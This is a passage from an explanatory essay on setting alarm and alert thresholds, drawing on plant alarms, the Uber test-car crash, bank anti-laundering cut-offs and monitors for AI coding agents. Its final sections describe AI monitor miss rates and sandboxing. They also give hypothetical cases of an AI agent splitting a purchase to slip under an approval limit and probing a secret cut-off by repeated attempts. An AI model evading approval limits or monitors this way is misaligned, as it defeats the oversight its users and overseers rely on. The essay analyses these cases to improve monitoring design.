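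The target alarm rates are based mainly on surveys of control rooms and experience of how much operators can handle, not on experiments that varied the alarm rate and counted accidents. A safety team that monitors AI agents should therefore calculate its own rate from how many alerts its reviewers can handle. A reviewer who has to read a long record of an agent's actions may need 30 minutes per alert, so one alert every 10 minutes would require three people. The requirement to name an action also applies to AI monitoring. An alert that an agent's behaviour "looks unusual" is of little use unless the rule also specifies who will review it, how soon, and what they may stop.

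A language model that supervises a plant can read 275 alarms almost at once, but the software around it has limits. In the simulated plant that Alhazmi studied, alarms triggered calls to the model, subject to a minimum interval between calls and a maximum number of calls per run, which was 12 in one example. A flood of minor alarms early in an emergency could use up those calls. The model's main advantage was in diagnosis. It identified the cause in all 15 runs that threatened to trip the plant, while a fixed table of responses to alarm thresholds identified it in two. But the table kept the plant within its limits just as often, so a correct response to those disturbances did not depend on knowing the cause.

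### Stopping an alarm from flickering

A single measurement that hovers near its limit can produce a flood of alarms. Suppose an alarm starts when pressure reaches 100 and clears as soon as it drops below 100. Readings of 99, 101, 98, 102, 97 and 101 would set it off three times. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using one value to start the alarm and another to clear it. If the alarm starts at 100 and clears only below 95, the same six readings cause one alarm, which stays on.

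The gap has to be wide compared with the noise in the readings. Suppose the true pressure is steady at 99.5, and the sensor takes a reading every second with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. If the errors are independent, the number of new alarms depends on the clearing value as follows:

| Alarm clears below | New alarms |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 13 a minute |
| 98 | About 3 a minute |
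| 95 | About one every three days |

Errors in successive readings usually resemble one another, so a real sensor would flicker less than this, but the gap would still matter.

Hysteresis doesn't delay the first alarm, which makes it safer than waiting to see whether a high reading lasts. But it can keep operators from noticing a second rise. If an alarm clears only below 95, and pressure falls to 96 and then climbs to 110, the alarm stays on throughout and nothing new alerts the operator, so a plant may need a separate alarm at a higher value. The clearing value also has to be above the normal range. If the plant usually runs at 96, the same alarm will stay on for days, and operators will learn to ignore it.

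The same technique suits an AI monitor whose score rises and falls during a task. For example, the monitor could pause an agent at a score of 80 and let it continue only when a new check scores below 70. The technique would not help with an action that does its damage at once, such as deleting a database, because the monitor has to act on the first high score.

Some operators prefer limits that change with conditions. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) describes a phone network in which fixed limits miss serious faults at busy times and cause unnecessary engineer visits at quiet ones. The researchers trained software to predict better limits for 10,648 cells, the areas that each piece of radio equipment covers. One limit was the number of minutes a cell may be out of action before an engineer visits.

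No record showed the right limit, so the researchers calculated one. They took the 75th percentile of past inactive time, halved it for evenings and raised it by a quarter for off-peak hours. They then scored the software on how closely it matched this formula. A high score therefore shows that the software learned the formula, but not whether engineers would catch more faults or make fewer wasted trips. A percentile-based limit also rises when outages become more common, so it could hide a gradual fault, as a self-adjusting cut-off does.

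### The Uber test car that waited before braking

A false alarm is more dangerous when software acts on it automatically, for example when a self-driving car brakes hard for a plastic bag. Uber's engineers tried to prevent such mistakes by delaying emergency braking in the company's test cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster build-up of braking than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the delay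 began.

The car's records give the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, who is pushing a bicycle across the road, and labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The label changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object; the software predicts she will stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
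| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and the one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up from her phone |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian, too close to stop within the software's braking limits. If the software could not avoid a collision within those limits, it did not brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact. Because of this rule, the software would not have braked hard even without the delay, though it would have sounded its warning and begun the gradual slowdown a second earlier.

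A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that if the software had braked at once, as hard as its limits allowed, the car would have hit her at about 32 to 35 mph. The improvement is small because the software limited how fast braking could build up, so full braking took more than a second to reach. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, 20 metres per second cubed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. A lower speed would have improved her chances, but the report can't establish whether she would have survived.

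The software also lost time before the delay began, because it detected the pedestrian 4.4 seconds before it recognised an emergency. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

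The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement of probable cause does not mention the delay. The board accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system expected to make errors, but it criticized the combination of the delay and the lack of braking to soften a crash for leaving too few layers of protection.

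The operator was the last safeguard, and Uber had reason to doubt that this safeguard was reliable. During the almost 32 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down 34% of the time, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she kept the phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during self-driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash with its system on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be too favourable, because the simulations assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians.

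After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages, checking the effect as it went, and then removed it. It also made the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. The company told investigators that false alarms had not increased. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at higher speeds.

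The case is relevant to any AI system that waits for confirmation before acting on a warning. The designer should count the wait as part of the response time, as with the fuel tank, and alert the human backup when the wait starts. An intermediate response can also reduce the harm from waiting. The car could have braked gently while it checked the hazard, and an AI agent can pause a payment while a monitor checks it again. Tests of such a rule must include cases where the warning comes too late to prevent all the harm, because a rule that acts only when it can prevent all of it will do nothing in those cases.

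### Testing a bank's cut-offs from both sides

Banks monitor customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. A typical rule raises an alert when a customer's cash deposits in a month exceed a set amount. An investigator then closes the alert or sends the authorities a suspicious activity report.

A bank checks whether a cut-off is in the right place by sampling cases just above and just below it, ideally without telling the investigators which side each case came from. Suppose they find that 10 of 200 cases above the cut-off deserve a report (5%) and 2 of 200 below it do (1%). If 3,000 customers a year fall in the band just below, lowering the cut-off to include them would produce about 30 more reports, each requiring 100 investigations. The bank can then decide whether one report justifies 100 investigations, the same comparison the ward made between its two cut-offs.

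If investigators find 2 reportable cases in a sample of 200, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the 3,000 customers could include as few as four reportable cases or as many as 107. If investigators had found none in 200, there could still be about 45. The method also can't find launderers who are far below the cut-off or who use a technique that the rule doesn't measure. To find those, the bank needs either a random sample of all its customers or cases that the police discovered independently.

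People in the industry often claim that 90% to 95% of alerts are false, but few say how they counted. One of the better sources is a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association for large American banks. The 19 participating banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. This does not mean that exactly 96% of the alerts were false, because one report can cover several alerts, and a report does not prove that a crime took place. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to an enquiry from law enforcement, though investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

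The survey therefore measured workload and what banks chose to report, and the trade association had an interest in showing that the rules were burdensome. The actual positive predictive value is unknown, and sensitivity is even harder to estimate because successful laundering isn't labeled in the data. An AI developer faces the same problem when it monitors for misuse. It can count the alerts that its reviewers uphold, but it can't calculate what share of misuse it catches unless it plants test cases or finds misuse another way.

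### When people know where the limit is

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they add up a customer's cash transactions within a day. The threshold is public, so someone with $27,000 in cash can try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days, although splitting transactions for this purpose is a crime. Banks respond with further rules, such as an alert for several deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 within a few weeks, and keep the details secret.

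A deposit just under the reporting limit is weak evidence of crime. A shop may take in about $9,500 a week, and some people avoid reports because they dislike paperwork. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the government had seized money from people for splitting deposits to stay under the limit. In about nine out of ten, the money appeared to come from legal sources. Investigators had correctly identified people who were avoiding the limit, but the limit was meant to help find people who were hiding other crimes.

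Published limits on AI can have the same effect. A developer that wants to avoid the European Union's stricter duties can plan a training run just below 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of models there would suggest that the limit is influencing their design, but it would not show that those models are dangerous. Splitting can also happen without intent to evade. Suppose a company requires approval for any purchase over $500 by an AI agent. If the purchasing software rejects a $900 equipment order, the agent may place two $450 orders because that is the easiest way to finish its task. Limiting the agent's total spending over a day or a project closes this gap better than lowering the limit on each purchase.

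Keeping a cut-off secret makes it harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to criticise. A regulator can publish the legal duty and let the organisation keep its detailed monitoring rules confidential, as happens in banking. Secrecy may not last against an AI agent, which can work out the cut-off by making many attempts and seeing which ones fail.

### Approval requests from AI agents

Many AI agents that write software ask the user's permission before they edit a file or run a command. Anthropic reported in a 2026 engineering post on the "auto mode" of its programming agent, Claude Code, that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. The company was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, as doctors may stop reading alerts.

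User fatigue is an inference from the measured 93% approval rate. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user could approve 99.9% of requests. Users who rejected 7% probably rejected many for reasons other than danger, such as preferring a different solution. As with hospital overrides, the rate doesn't show whether users approved requests carefully or automatically. A developer could find out by inserting harmless test requests that look dangerous and counting how often users reject them.

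One of two changes Anthropic made to reduce permission requests was a sandbox, an area where the agent can work freely because the operating system blocks its access to other files and websites. The company reported in 2025 that this cut requests by 84% in its internal use. A sandbox replaces many judgements with one boundary, so its safety depends on where that boundary is and whether it holds.

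The other change was auto mode itself, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions were dangerous, the reviewer would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones, so only about 17% of its blocks would be correct. So many false blocks may be acceptable, because a blocked agent can usually try another way without disturbing anyone. The agent stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. At this error rate, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 false blocks.

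These figures don't show whether auto mode is safer than asking the user, because Anthropic did not report what share of the same 52 actions users would have stopped. Auto mode is probably safer for someone who approves everything and less safe for someone who reads each request carefully.

The choice of reviewer also matters. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested several ways of checking actions proposed by language models in a simulated chemical plant with 22 alarms. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, and no checks, the plant stopped 13 times over 20 fault scenarios. It stopped 15 times when a language model judged the proposals, and seven times when ordinary code checked them against fixed conditions, such as the agent's authority and the operating procedures. With only 20 scenarios, the difference between 13 and 15 could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the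 language model judge helped.

Developers can enforce fixed limits in code, use a model to judge actions that need interpretation, and ask the user only about actions that are both serious and hard to reverse. If that reduces requests from 100 a day to three, the user is more likely to read each one. Developers should still include test requests, since a user who sees few requests may approve them without reading.
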